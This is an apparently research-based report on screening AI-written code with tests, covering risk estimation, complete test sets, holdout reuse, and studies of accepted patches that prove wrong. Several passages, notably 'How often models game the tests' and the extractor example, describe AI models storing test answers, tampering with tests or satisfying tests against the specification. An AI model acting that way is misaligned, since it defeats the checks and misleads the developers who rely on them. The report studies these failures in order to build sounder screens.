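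Good-Turing can greatly overestimate the risk when one input has several features. If only one input enters a 50-line function, it adds 50 to the count of lines seen once, and the estimate rises by 50/*n* instead of 1/*n*. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme developed an estimator that accounts for such connections. Its median error was one-fifth that of Good-Turing, and a tester who relied on Good-Turing would waste seven times more time before deciding to stop.

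The estimate can also be too low. Many fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and generate variations of them, so the distribution of inputs changes during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias*. The chance of finding a particular error may then rise, but an estimate that assumes a fixed distribution doesn't account for this. In earlier experiments, Böhme ran AFL, a fuzzer of this kind, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate despite the bias and improved as the campaigns got longer.

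A more serious problem for a safety screen is that the estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and faults the oracle can detect. If a fuzzer tests the binary search on arrays of up to 1,000 elements, it will eventually run every possible path many times. The estimate then falls to zero even though the overflow remains.

An older method, *error seeding*, has a similar weakness. Someone adds artificial faults to a program and counts how many the testers find. If the tests find 16 of 20 artificial faults and 8 real ones, the program probably had about 10 real faults, so about 2 remain. But Zhu and colleagues report that artificial faults are generally easier to find than real ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher.

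### Polynomials

A finite test set can be complete if the candidates belong to a restricted class. For example, if the specification and every candidate are polynomials of degree at most *d*, then *d* + 1 different inputs are enough to tell whether a candidate is correct. If a candidate gives the right answer on all of them, the difference between it and the correct polynomial is zero at *d* + 1 points. A polynomial of degree at most *d* can't have that many zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the candidate and the correct polynomial are identical.

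If the specification is *x*² and *d* is 2, a candidate that gives the right outputs for 0, 1 and 2 is correct for every number. Two inputs wouldn't be enough, since *x* and *x*² agree at both 0 and 1.

With more variables, the number of tests increases to match the number of coefficients. A polynomial of degree at most 3 in ten variables has up to 286 coefficients, so 286 well-chosen tests are enough. Zeil's work on blind spots uses a similar argument. If the possible mistakes in a comparison form a vector space of dimension *k*, then at most *k* well-chosen program paths to the comparison are enough to test it.

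The guarantee depends on exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around, 2³¹*x* equals 0 for every even *x*, so tests at 0 and 2 can't distinguish this degree-1 polynomial from zero, although the two differ at 1.

### Sorting networks

A *comparator network* sorts *n* values with a list of steps that is the same whatever the values are. Each step compares the values in two positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. For example, the step [1:3] compares the values in positions 1 and 3.

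According to the *zero-one principle*, a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list. To see why, suppose a network leaves some list out of order, with a value *v* ahead of a smaller one. In the original list, replace every value of at least *v* with 1 and every smaller value with 0. This never makes the smaller of two values the larger, so the network's output on the new list is the old output with the same replacements. That output has a 1 ahead of a 0, so the network also fails on a list of 0s and 1s.

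There are 2ⁿ lists of *n* zeros and ones, and *n* + 1 of them are already in order. No network can put those out of order, because a step swaps two values only if the larger one comes first. The other 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 lists therefore form a complete test set. For 16 values that is 65,519 tests, compared with about 21 trillion possible orderings of 16 different numbers.

If the tests contain only 0s and 1s, none of these lists can be left out, because for each one there is a network that fails on that list and no other. For three values, these are the networks:

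| Network | The only list it fails on | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| [2:3], [1:2] | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| [1:3], [1:2] | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| [1:3], [2:3] | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| [1:2], [2:3] | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

Longer lists work the same way. Suppose a network for *n* − 1 values fails only on the list *s*, and its output for *s* is one swap of neighbours away from being sorted. Adding steps that compare neighbours from the end to the beginning, [*n*−1:*n*], ..., [1:2], gives a network that fails only on *s* followed by 0. Adding steps that compare each position with the last one instead, [1:*n*], [2:*n*], ..., [*n*−1:*n*], gives a network that fails only on *s* followed by 1. Both sequences insert a new value correctly into a sorted list. After *s*, each sequence sorts the list for one final value and leaves two neighbours in the wrong order for the other. By symmetry, values can also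 be added at the beginning. Starting from the list 1, 0 and the network with no steps, these additions produce every unsorted list of 0s and 1s.

Using other numbers can reduce how many tests are needed. For three values, the lists 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 together replace all four lists in the table.

### Finite-state machines

A *finite-state machine* has a limited number of states. Its current state and the next input determine both its output and its next state. Suppose a motor controller must refuse to start after an emergency stop until someone resets it:

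| State | Start | Stop | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Run the motor, stay in Ready | Motor off, go to Locked | Motor off, stay in Ready |
| Locked | Refuse, stay in Locked | Motor off, stay in Locked | Motor off, go to Ready |

A faulty candidate rejects the first start in Locked but then moves to Ready, so pressing start twice runs the motor. The sequence start, reset, stop, stop, reset, stop, start exercises all six entries in the table, but the faulty candidate gives the right output every time because the test ends just before the mistake would have an effect.

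Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gives a method that catches such errors. For this controller it works as follows:

1. Find a set *W* of input sequences that distinguishes every pair of states. Here *W* needs only "start", which runs the motor in Ready but not in Locked.
2. Find a set *P* of input sequences that reaches every state and then tries every input there. Here *P* contains the empty sequence, start, stop, reset, and stop followed by each of the three inputs.
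3. Follow each sequence in *P* with each sequence in *W*, beginning from the initial state each time.

This gives seven tests, but two of them are the beginnings of others, so five runs are enough. One of the runs is stop, start, start, which exposes the faulty candidate.

These five runs are complete for candidates with at most two states. A three-state candidate could refuse two starts and accept the third, and it would pass them all. Chow therefore requires an upper limit *m* on the number of states. If the original machine has *n* states and *X* is the set of inputs, the third step uses a larger set in place of *W*:

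*Z* = *W* ∪ *XW* ∪ ... ∪ *X*ᵐ⁻ⁿ*W*.

Here *XW* means any one input followed by a sequence in *W*, and the last term puts *m* − *n* inputs before a sequence in *W*. With *m* = 3, the tests include the sequence stop, start, start, start, which exposes the three-state candidate. Chow proves that two machines with the same inputs are equivalent exactly when they give the same outputs on every sequence from *P* followed by one from *Z*. The result applies to machines with at most *m* states, none of them redundant or unreachable.

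Each extra state makes the tests longer and greatly increases their number. With three inputs and ten extra states, the last term alone contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences to try after each sequence in *P*.

Chow applied the method by hand to three designs, assuming no extra states. A process-control design with five states and four inputs needed 48 sequences, which revealed a subtle error that testing every branch could have missed. A graphics system with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 sequences, which revealed eight errors that testing every branch would also have found.

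### Where the guarantees end

All three guarantees disappear if the candidates can contain arbitrary code:

| Complete test set | A faulty program that passes it |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2, for a polynomial of degree at most 2 that should equal *x*² | A program that computes *x*² + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) |
| All unsorted lists of 0s and 1s, for a comparator network | A program that sorts lists of 0s and 1s and returns all other lists unchanged |
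| Chow's sequences, for a controller with at most *m* states | A controller that counts refused starts and runs the motor once the count is higher than any test reaches |

Running more tests of the same kind can't show that a candidate belongs to the class, because a program outside the class can behave like one inside it on any finite set of inputs. A developer has to establish membership another way, for example by reading the code.

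It may be simpler to have the AI system produce a list of coefficients, a list of comparator steps or a table of states instead of code, and have a fixed program carry it out. Checking that a list or table has the right form is easy. The same test set then works for every candidate in the class, however many there are and however the AI system produced them. The developer still has to trust the fixed program and the oracle.

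This works only for software that fits one of these forms. In one project that Chow examined, modules designed around finite-state machines made up about a quarter of the compiled code. Even for those modules, his method checks only the order in which the program performs its operations. Finding an operation that handles data incorrectly requires separate tests.

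## Candidates produced with the tests in view

A complete test set works no matter how an AI system produced the candidates. With random tests, the earlier calculations hold only if the candidates existed before the tests were drawn. Many coding systems break this condition because they use tests to write the code as well as to judge it.

### A program that stores the answers

An AI system that has seen the four extractor tests could write a candidate that throws an exception only for the entries `../../evil.txt`, `/tmp/evil-absolute.txt` and `../extract-evil/evil.txt`, and unpacks everything else without a check. The candidate would pass all four tests, but an attacker could get past it by renaming the file.

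A program that stores every visible answer is the extreme case of fitting code to tests. It passes the visible tests whatever its failure rate ε, so the formula (1 − ε)ᵏ for the probability of passing *k* tests doesn't apply to them. The formula still applies to random tests that had no part in producing the program. If the program fails on half of all inputs, it has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten such tests. Real candidates rarely just store answers, but they may handle only the tested examples and a few similar cases.

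Tests can shape a candidate in four ways:

1. The tests guide the search. A model may read the test files before it writes any code, or a repair tool may look for edits that make them pass.
2. The system feeds test results back to the model, which revises its code and tries again.
3. The same model writes the tests and the code, so one misreading of the task can affect both.
4. The model's training data contained the tests or a reference solution.

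### Why repeated feedback weakens a test set

Choosing a candidate by its test results doesn't by itself break independence. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents such as Agentless, which generates several patches and chooses among them, with agents such as SWE-agent, which keeps revising one. The union bound covers the whole pool if all the patches exist before anyone draws the tests, but when each patch depends on the previous one's results, there is no fixed pool to count.

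*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies the same problem in machine learning. Researchers usually set aside a *holdout set* of data to check a model, but they often adjust the model after seeing the result and check it again on the same data. Repeated checks can then make the model look better than it is. One of the paper's arguments bounds this error by counting how much information the researchers have received from the checks.

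The argument carries over to software tests. Suppose a system receives *b* bits of feedback about *k* random tests before it writes its final candidate. There are at most 2ᵇ possible messages, so there are at most 2ᵇ final candidates that it could write, once we fix any random choices in the generator. Each candidate with a failure rate of at least ε passes with probability at most exp(−ε*k*). The chance that the final candidate is this faulty and still passes is therefore at most

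2ᵇ exp(−ε*k*).

Every extra bit doubles this limit. At ε = 0.001, a developer needs about 693 more tests to offset each one. The table gives the number of tests needed to keep the limit at 1%.

| What the system learns | Bits | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4,606 |
| Whether the whole test set passed, for up to 10,000 candidates, stopping at the first pass | 13.3 | 13,816 |
| Whether each of 10,000 candidates beat the best so far, with at most ten improvements | 111 | about 82,000 |
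| Any yes-or-no fact about the tests, once for each of 10,000 candidates | 10,000 | 6.9 million |
| Which individual tests a candidate failed | up to *k* per candidate | no number is enough |

The second row needs no more tests than a fixed pool of 10,000 candidates. If the system stops at the first candidate that passes, each new candidate can depend only on the fact that all the earlier ones failed. Only one history of results is possible at each stage, so the tests have no influence on which candidate comes next.

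The third row works because improvements are rare. A record of 10,000 answers that are nearly all "no" can be described briefly by listing the few places where the answer was "yes". Dwork and colleagues use this idea in SparseValidate, a method for answering yes-or-no questions about holdout data.

In the last row, each additional test gives the system another bit, and offsetting that bit takes hundreds more tests. The formula describes the worst case, and a language model may use the feedback poorly, but the formula can't rule out a program like the extractor with three stored answers.

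### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues also designed *Thresholdout*, a method that lets a developer query a holdout set many times. The developer has full access to one set of data and restricted access to the holdout set. In a software screen, these would be the visible tests and the held-out tests.

When the developer submits a candidate, Thresholdout compares its pass rates on the visible and held-out tests. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus random noise, it returns the visible pass rate, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out pass rate with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

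The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, meaning that replacing any one held-out test barely changes the probability of any answer. The developer therefore can't learn much about particular tests, even from many answers. The number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out tests, *n*, as long as the number of times the visible results mislead grows no faster than *n*².

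Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit many models and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Under this rule, the leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step η, and rounds the score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A team could submit one set of answers, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score went up. An ordinary leaderboard that showed exact scores would reveal every correct answer after 1,001 submissions. With η = 0.05, the Ladder would not show whether a change helped, because each change moves the score by only 0.001.

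Scores run from 0 to 1, so the published score can improve only about 1/η times, and the full record again has a short description. For *N* submissions and *n* test items, Blum and Hardt prove that the best published score is off by at most roughly (log *N* / *n*)^(1/3), and that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about (log *N* / *n*)^(1/2). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of *N*.

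The Ladder works less well if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case, but the number of test items required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A hundred AI agents that share their results but receive separate feedback would be much like one participant with a hundred accounts.

Neither method suits a safety screen very well, because both keep a reported score close to the true one, whereas a screen has to detect rare failures. Thresholdout's guarantee requires at least 6.4 million held-out tests to estimate a candidate's pass rate to within 0.001 with 99% confidence. A fixed pool of 10,000 candidates needs only 13,816 tests at ε = 0.001.

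Reusing a test set doesn't always do much harm. Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on submissions from a real Kaggle competition. The ordinary leaderboard's errors were mostly small enough to be explained by chance, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking.

### Patches revised until a test passed

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches pass a visible test but fail withheld ones. The study used TDD-Bench Verified, which contains 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Agentless wrote a patch and another tool, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue description and the original code. Both tools used the same language model.

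If the patch failed the generated test, the model received the test, the logs and other information about the failure, and chose whether to change the patch or the test. This continued for up to 15 rounds. Ahmed and colleagues then ran the patches on the benchmark's own tests, which the model had not seen.

| Model | Stage | Passed the generated test | Failed withheld tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
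| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First patch | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | First patch | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

The overall shares rose only slightly because revision added just 22 passing patches for each model. However, 14 of the 22 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 13 of the 22 from GPT-4o failed the withheld tests.

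In one task, the admin pages of the web framework Django displayed JSON data in Python's format, with single quotes instead of double. The generated test checked one simple value. The revised patch converted that value correctly but displayed an empty placeholder for any data that JSON can't represent. The withheld tests included such a value and required Django to display it in its original form.

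The experiment doesn't show that feedback caused all these failures. Revision started only when the first patch and the test disagreed, so the revised patches were probably for harder tasks. Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate weak patches from weak tests, and some of the benchmark's own tests reject correct patches. Wu and colleagues also caution against concluding from the results that every form of test-guided revision makes repairs worse.

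Eight of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's newly passing patches also passed the withheld tests. One of the eight had been correct before revision, and revision broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five tasks.

Hiding the test from the model didn't clearly help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given only the test's pass/fail result and some diagnostic hints, 18 more patches passed, and 13 of them failed the withheld tests. Without the hints, 14 more passed, and 8 of them failed the withheld tests. Fewer patches passed, but the numbers are too small to show that those patches were more reliable.

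Even a good visible test covers only part of what a patch must do. When Ahmed and colleagues also let the models see the benchmark's tests for the issue itself, some patches passed these tests but broke existing behaviour and failed other tests. This happened with 13 of the 223 passing patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22 of the 194 from GPT-4o.

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Both are well behind current models, so the percentages may be out of date.

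### When the same model writes the tests and the code

Suppose a function fails only on an empty list. A model that overlooks this case may write a patch that handles only non-empty lists, then test it with a non-empty list. The patch passes, but the bug remains. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use this example in *EXECCRITIC* to explain why they assigned patching and test writing to separate agents.

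In Tao and colleagues' system, a test agent reads the issue and the original code, then writes a test that must fail on that code. A script locks the test so that a repair agent can't change it while revising its patch up to five times. The test agent never sees the patch, but as Tao and colleagues point out, the two agents can still misread the issue in the same way.

The benefit depended on which model wrote the tests. A repair agent based on a Qwen 3.5 model resolved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without generated tests. It resolved 57.3% with tests from the same Qwen model and 65.3% with tests from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Qwen model succeeded only 22.2% of the time in writing a test that failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, so much of the feedback from its tests probably misled the repair agent.

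Tao and colleagues then trained one version of the Qwen model to write tests and another to repair code. The success rate for writing tests rose to 62.2%, and the two agents together resolved 72.6% of tasks. The trained repair agent resolved 68.3% without any generated tests, so most of the improvement came from better repair.

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied programs for the controllers that run industrial machinery. These controllers repeatedly perform a scan, in which they read their inputs, run the program and update their outputs. A candidate passed one of the 301 tasks only if its outputs matched those of a hidden reference program after every scan. Faulty programs often return to the right outputs later, so checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of the failures in a sample of 157.

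Eight models each wrote a set of tests from the task description. Each model then wrote five programs in a separate context, without access to the tests, and had one chance to repair each program that didn't compile. The system chose the program that did best on the tests.

This raised the pass rate from 74.63% for a single program to 83.31%, but the tests contributed little of the gain. Taking the first program that compiled after repair gave a pass rate of 81.69%. Choosing by test results instead changed 49 of the 2,408 results from fail to pass and 10 from pass to fail, and used about 50% more tokens.

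The models' tests were often wrong. In a closer look at 24 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran 138 of the models' test sets on the reference programs, which passed every test in only 75 of the sets. A system that required programs to pass every test would often have rejected a correct one. Ranking programs by the number of tests they passed avoided this, but in 21 cases a faulty program passed more tests than a correct one in the same pool. Generating eight programs instead of five gave the system more correct programs to choose from, but it chose a correct one four fewer times.

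The study didn't compare separate contexts with a shared one, or tests from the same model with tests from another, so it can't show how many errors came from a shared misreading of the task.

### Tests and solutions in the training data

A model may have learned the tests or the fix before screening begins, as when GPT-5.2 recalled a Django parameter that the task description didn't require. Withholding the test files during the task can't prevent this.

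Wu and colleagues distinguish memorising solutions from fitting code to visible tests. The two problems can occur separately, because a new task can have weak tests and a model can have memorised the solution to a task with strong tests. A memorised fix may be correct, but if a developer uses old tasks to estimate how often a model's patches are right, memorised fixes make the estimate too high for new tasks.

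One remedy is to use tasks newer than the model's training data. LiveCodeBench does this with contest problems labelled by release date, and SWE-bench Goes Live with recent GitHub issues. A lower score on newer tasks isn't enough to show memorisation, because the newer tasks may be harder.

### How often models game the tests

A model can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the tests or the scoring instead of doing the task. Baker and others, cited by Ahmed and colleagues, found that training on coding tasks can lead models to interfere with the tests instead of improving the code.

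*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so any candidate that passes must violate the specification. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks. This shows that a model may satisfy the tests at the expense of the specification when the two conflict. The figure doesn't estimate how many passes are illegitimate on ordinary tasks, where a model can also pass by writing correct code.

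Gaming can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, but over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider either figure robust.

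### Keeping the final tests independent

Held-out tests are the most direct remedy. A program that stores the answers to the visible tests will probably fail the held-out ones. Held-out tests can also expose narrower errors, as they did in 22 of the patches from Iranmanesh and colleagues' repair loop.

A held-out test stops being held out once its details reach the system that writes the code. A developer who wants to use a failure for repair can move that input to the visible tests and replace it with a new held-out one. Otherwise, the screen can report only a single pass or fail for the whole held-out set and stop at the first candidate that passes. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 attempts then need no more random tests than a fixed pool of 10,000 candidates does.

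Fresh tests are better still if a program can generate the inputs and judge the results. For the extractor, a script could create new random archives for each candidate and check whether any file appears outside the target. The candidate can't have been fitted to these archives through earlier feedback, however detailed, because the script creates them after the candidate exists. The screen already runs every candidate on *k* inputs, so using new inputs needn't add runs. On tasks like those in SWE-bench, a person often has to write each test, so fresh ones for every candidate would be too expensive.

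Limiting test feedback protects a test set but makes repair harder. A system can avoid much of this trade-off by giving the model full results on the visible tests and using a separate set for the final decision.

Held-out or fresh tests don't help if they come from a source that never produces the dangerous input. A different test author may think of cases the first one missed, but even someone who knows about zip slip attacks and hasn't seen the extractor's patch might not think to test a sibling directory.

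## How often accepted patches prove wrong

Several research groups have re-judged AI-written patches that automatic checks had accepted, using stricter standards. They found fault with about a tenth to about half of the patches, depending on the set of patches and the judge.

### Plausible patches and correct ones

In 2015, researchers in automatic program repair were already measuring how often patches that pass the available tests, called plausible patches, fail to meet the specification. Tools such as GenProg searched variants of a faulty program for one that passed its tests. Wu and colleagues recount that when Qi and others re-ran patches from such tools, some failed the intended checks, and others passed them but broke something the program was supposed to do.

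Smith and others, also in 2015, evaluated repairs of small programs with tests that weren't used to make the repairs. Patches built against stronger tests did better on these separate tests. Some patches still failed them after being made smaller, as did some patches written by novice programmers.

Security patches are often tested with a *proof of concept* (PoC), an input that triggers a known vulnerability. A patch that blocks one PoC has not removed the vulnerability if another input can still trigger it. The 2016 extractor, for example, blocked `../../evil.txt` but left the sibling directory open. In 41% of Iranmanesh and colleagues' repair runs, a patch blocked the first exploit but not a later one.

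### Bug fixes under wider tests

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the 877 plausible patches that three coding agents produced for SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' existing test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

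A tool called PatchDiff looks for differences between an agent's patch and the developers' patch that no existing test would reveal. It traces which functions lead to the code that a patch changes, gives a language model both patches, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

One of these patches was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but with automatic evaluation off, it also rejected the ordinary point (1, 2). The developers fixed the check to test whether a coordinate's imaginary part is zero. The agent's patch instead skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This makes (1, 2) work, but it also lets through points with imaginary coordinates, a case the benchmark's tests did not cover.

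A patch can differ from the developers' patch and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51, probably in part because of vague task descriptions. They estimated that about 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

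This estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. If they were wrong as often as the decided ones (22 of 26), at least a quarter of the plausible patches would be wrong. The true share is probably lower, because it is easier to show that a patch is wrong than that it is right, since one clear violation is enough.

A later project, SWE-ABS, applied stronger tests to many more submissions to the same benchmark. The researchers found tests tied to the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks. Such tests can reject a correct patch that works differently. After this check, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed, or 19.8%. Yu and colleagues had also found weak tests in SWE-bench collections, as had OpenAI.

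### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR published a review of 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers were four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the Python projects in the benchmark. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

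The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so if maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

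Some of these refusals had nothing to do with what the code does. The maintainers chose one main reason for each: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the problem. A verbose patch that ignores the project's conventions may still meet its specification. The share of patches with wrong behaviour is therefore probably well below half, though the maintainers couldn't run tests during the review and may have missed some faults.

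The human baseline could be low because the maintainers were inconsistent about the last details. To check this, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this threshold, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

METR also asked the maintainers about 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task. OpenAI found far more unfair tests in the same benchmark, but it had picked tasks that its model kept failing.

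Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a patch after review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR considers its evidence too weak to show whether the gap is growing.

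### Security patches that passed every automatic check

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that found and patched vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written by hand so that models couldn't reproduce fixes from their training data.

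Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran two simpler tools on the same 63 vulnerabilities. The tools were Claude Code, a general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a small tool from the winning team that searches the code and writes a patch. Each tool received a crash report and an input that triggered the vulnerability. A patch had to build, stop the crash and pass functional tests. Two experts then checked whether it was correct.

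| Tool | Vulnerabilities with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Found wrong by the experts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 | 37.7% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 | 45.6% |

Each tool had three runs per vulnerability, and one good patch seems to have been enough to count as a success. If so, the share of individual patches that were wrong may have been higher.

The experts found that some patches only hid the symptom, for example by putting a fixed limit on the number of iterations in an infinite loop. Others blocked one path to the fault but left another open. One caused a memory leak by removing a line that freed memory.

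Another group of patches stopped the attack but changed what the program did for ordinary users. One patch made an image library produce the wrong colours along edges. Another, in a library that unpacks archives, changed the relative paths in symbolic links to absolute ones, when the correct fix was to check that the links didn't lead outside the target directory. A safety specification like the one for the plexus-utils extractor wouldn't forbid this change, but the links would break if anyone moved the unpacked files.

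Zhang and colleagues put the error rate of the more accurate competition systems at 16% to 21%. These figures appear to be the shares of two teams' submitted patches that the competition didn't accept, which is a different measure from the experts' review. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several exploits, run a fuzzer on the patched program, or have a model criticise the patch. One team that fuzzed every patch for five minutes had no wrong submissions, although the vulnerabilities it patched may also have been easier.

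MultiRetrieval used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now well out of date. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, which won the competition, describes a test of ten newer agent-model combinations on 63 crashes from the final. The team has since reported that general-purpose agents with the best models patch these vulnerabilities well.

### A crash in the wrong place

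When a program crashes, a memory-error detector prints the *crash stack*, the list of functions that were running at the time. The mistake that caused the crash may be outside those functions.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler translates a Ruby program into simpler instructions, which its virtual machine carries out. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes failed to do this when there were exactly 15. Given a count of 15, the virtual machine treated the first value as an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

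The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value really was an array. This stopped the crash but left two problems:

- Other functions in the virtual machine read their arguments in the same way without the new check, so a similar call to one of them still caused the illegal read.
- If the first argument happened to be a real array, it passed the check. The virtual machine then took its contents for the whole list of arguments and calculated a wrong answer without any error.

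A crash detector can catch the first problem if someone tries the right call. It can't catch the second, because nothing crashes.

Shen and colleagues found this pattern often in patches from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. In 92 tasks from an older benchmark, the developers had fixed the bug outside the crash stack. In 64% of these tasks, the agent changed a function on the stack and its patch still passed the PoC.

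### Validation with many exploits and ordinary inputs

PATCHBENCH contains 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, all chosen so that the correct fix lies outside the crash stack. Shen and colleagues prepared a reference patch for each one by hand. They then ran two kinds of fuzzer on the vulnerable program for ten minutes each. The first started from the proof-of-concept input and explored nearby behaviour, while the second explored the program more broadly. The first found a median of 33 new ways to trigger the same fault per vulnerability, and the second found a median of 4.

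They sorted the generated inputs by running them on both the vulnerable program and the reference version. Inputs that crashed only the vulnerable one became extra exploits, and inputs that crashed neither became ordinary test inputs. An agent's patch then had to meet four conditions:

1. None of the exploits causes a memory error.
2. None of the ordinary inputs causes a memory error.
3. On the ordinary inputs, the program's output matches that of the reference version.
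4. The program passes every project test that the reference version passes.

The first condition is the security validation, and the other three make up the semantic validation. The table gives results for five of the 11 agents, as percentages of the 213 tasks.

| Agent and model | Blocks the original PoC | Passes security validation | Passes semantic validation | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
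| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |

The best agent blocked the original PoC on 207 tasks, but 81 of those patches (39%) failed the full validation. The number of PoCs blocked was also a poor guide to which agent was better. OpenHands blocked far more PoCs with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks.

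Of the 81 failures, 41 were local checks at the point of the crash, as in mruby. Others removed the dangerous code along with the feature it belonged to. In nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, one agent prevented an overflow by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $15 per task increased the best agent's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and raising it to $25 added nothing more.

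The output comparison could reject correct patches that behave differently from the reference. Shen and colleagues examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that all were wrong. Without the check, the agents' scores would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average.

Even the full validation accepted some bad patches. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed it, about nine of 126, still left the underlying fault partly in place.

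The tasks behind these results were unusually difficult because every correct fix lies outside the crash stack. Agents often take the shortcut of patching a function in the crash stack, which was never enough here. Fewer patches would probably fail on vulnerabilities where the mistake and the crash are in the same function.

### Checking a patch without a reference

Outside a benchmark, there is no reference patch to compare with, so *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) compares the patched program with the vulnerable one. A patch has to change how the program handles the exploit, but on inputs that never caused a crash, the patched program should usually behave as it did before.

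One example comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. A function converted a name to a number and used that number as an array index without checking that the array was long enough. A faulty patch tested the wrong condition and rejected every name that the function could read, including all the valid ones. The patched program built, blocked the exploit and passed the project's tests. Testing a single valid name is enough to expose the fault, because the original program creates a file for that name and the patched one does not.

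Sarker and Lahiri tried the idea on 251 patches that had changed a program's behaviour in this way. Existing checks detected 6% of them. Running the old and new programs side by side detected 64%, and having a language model look for inputs on which they would differ raised this to 79%. However, a model may also report differences that don't exist.

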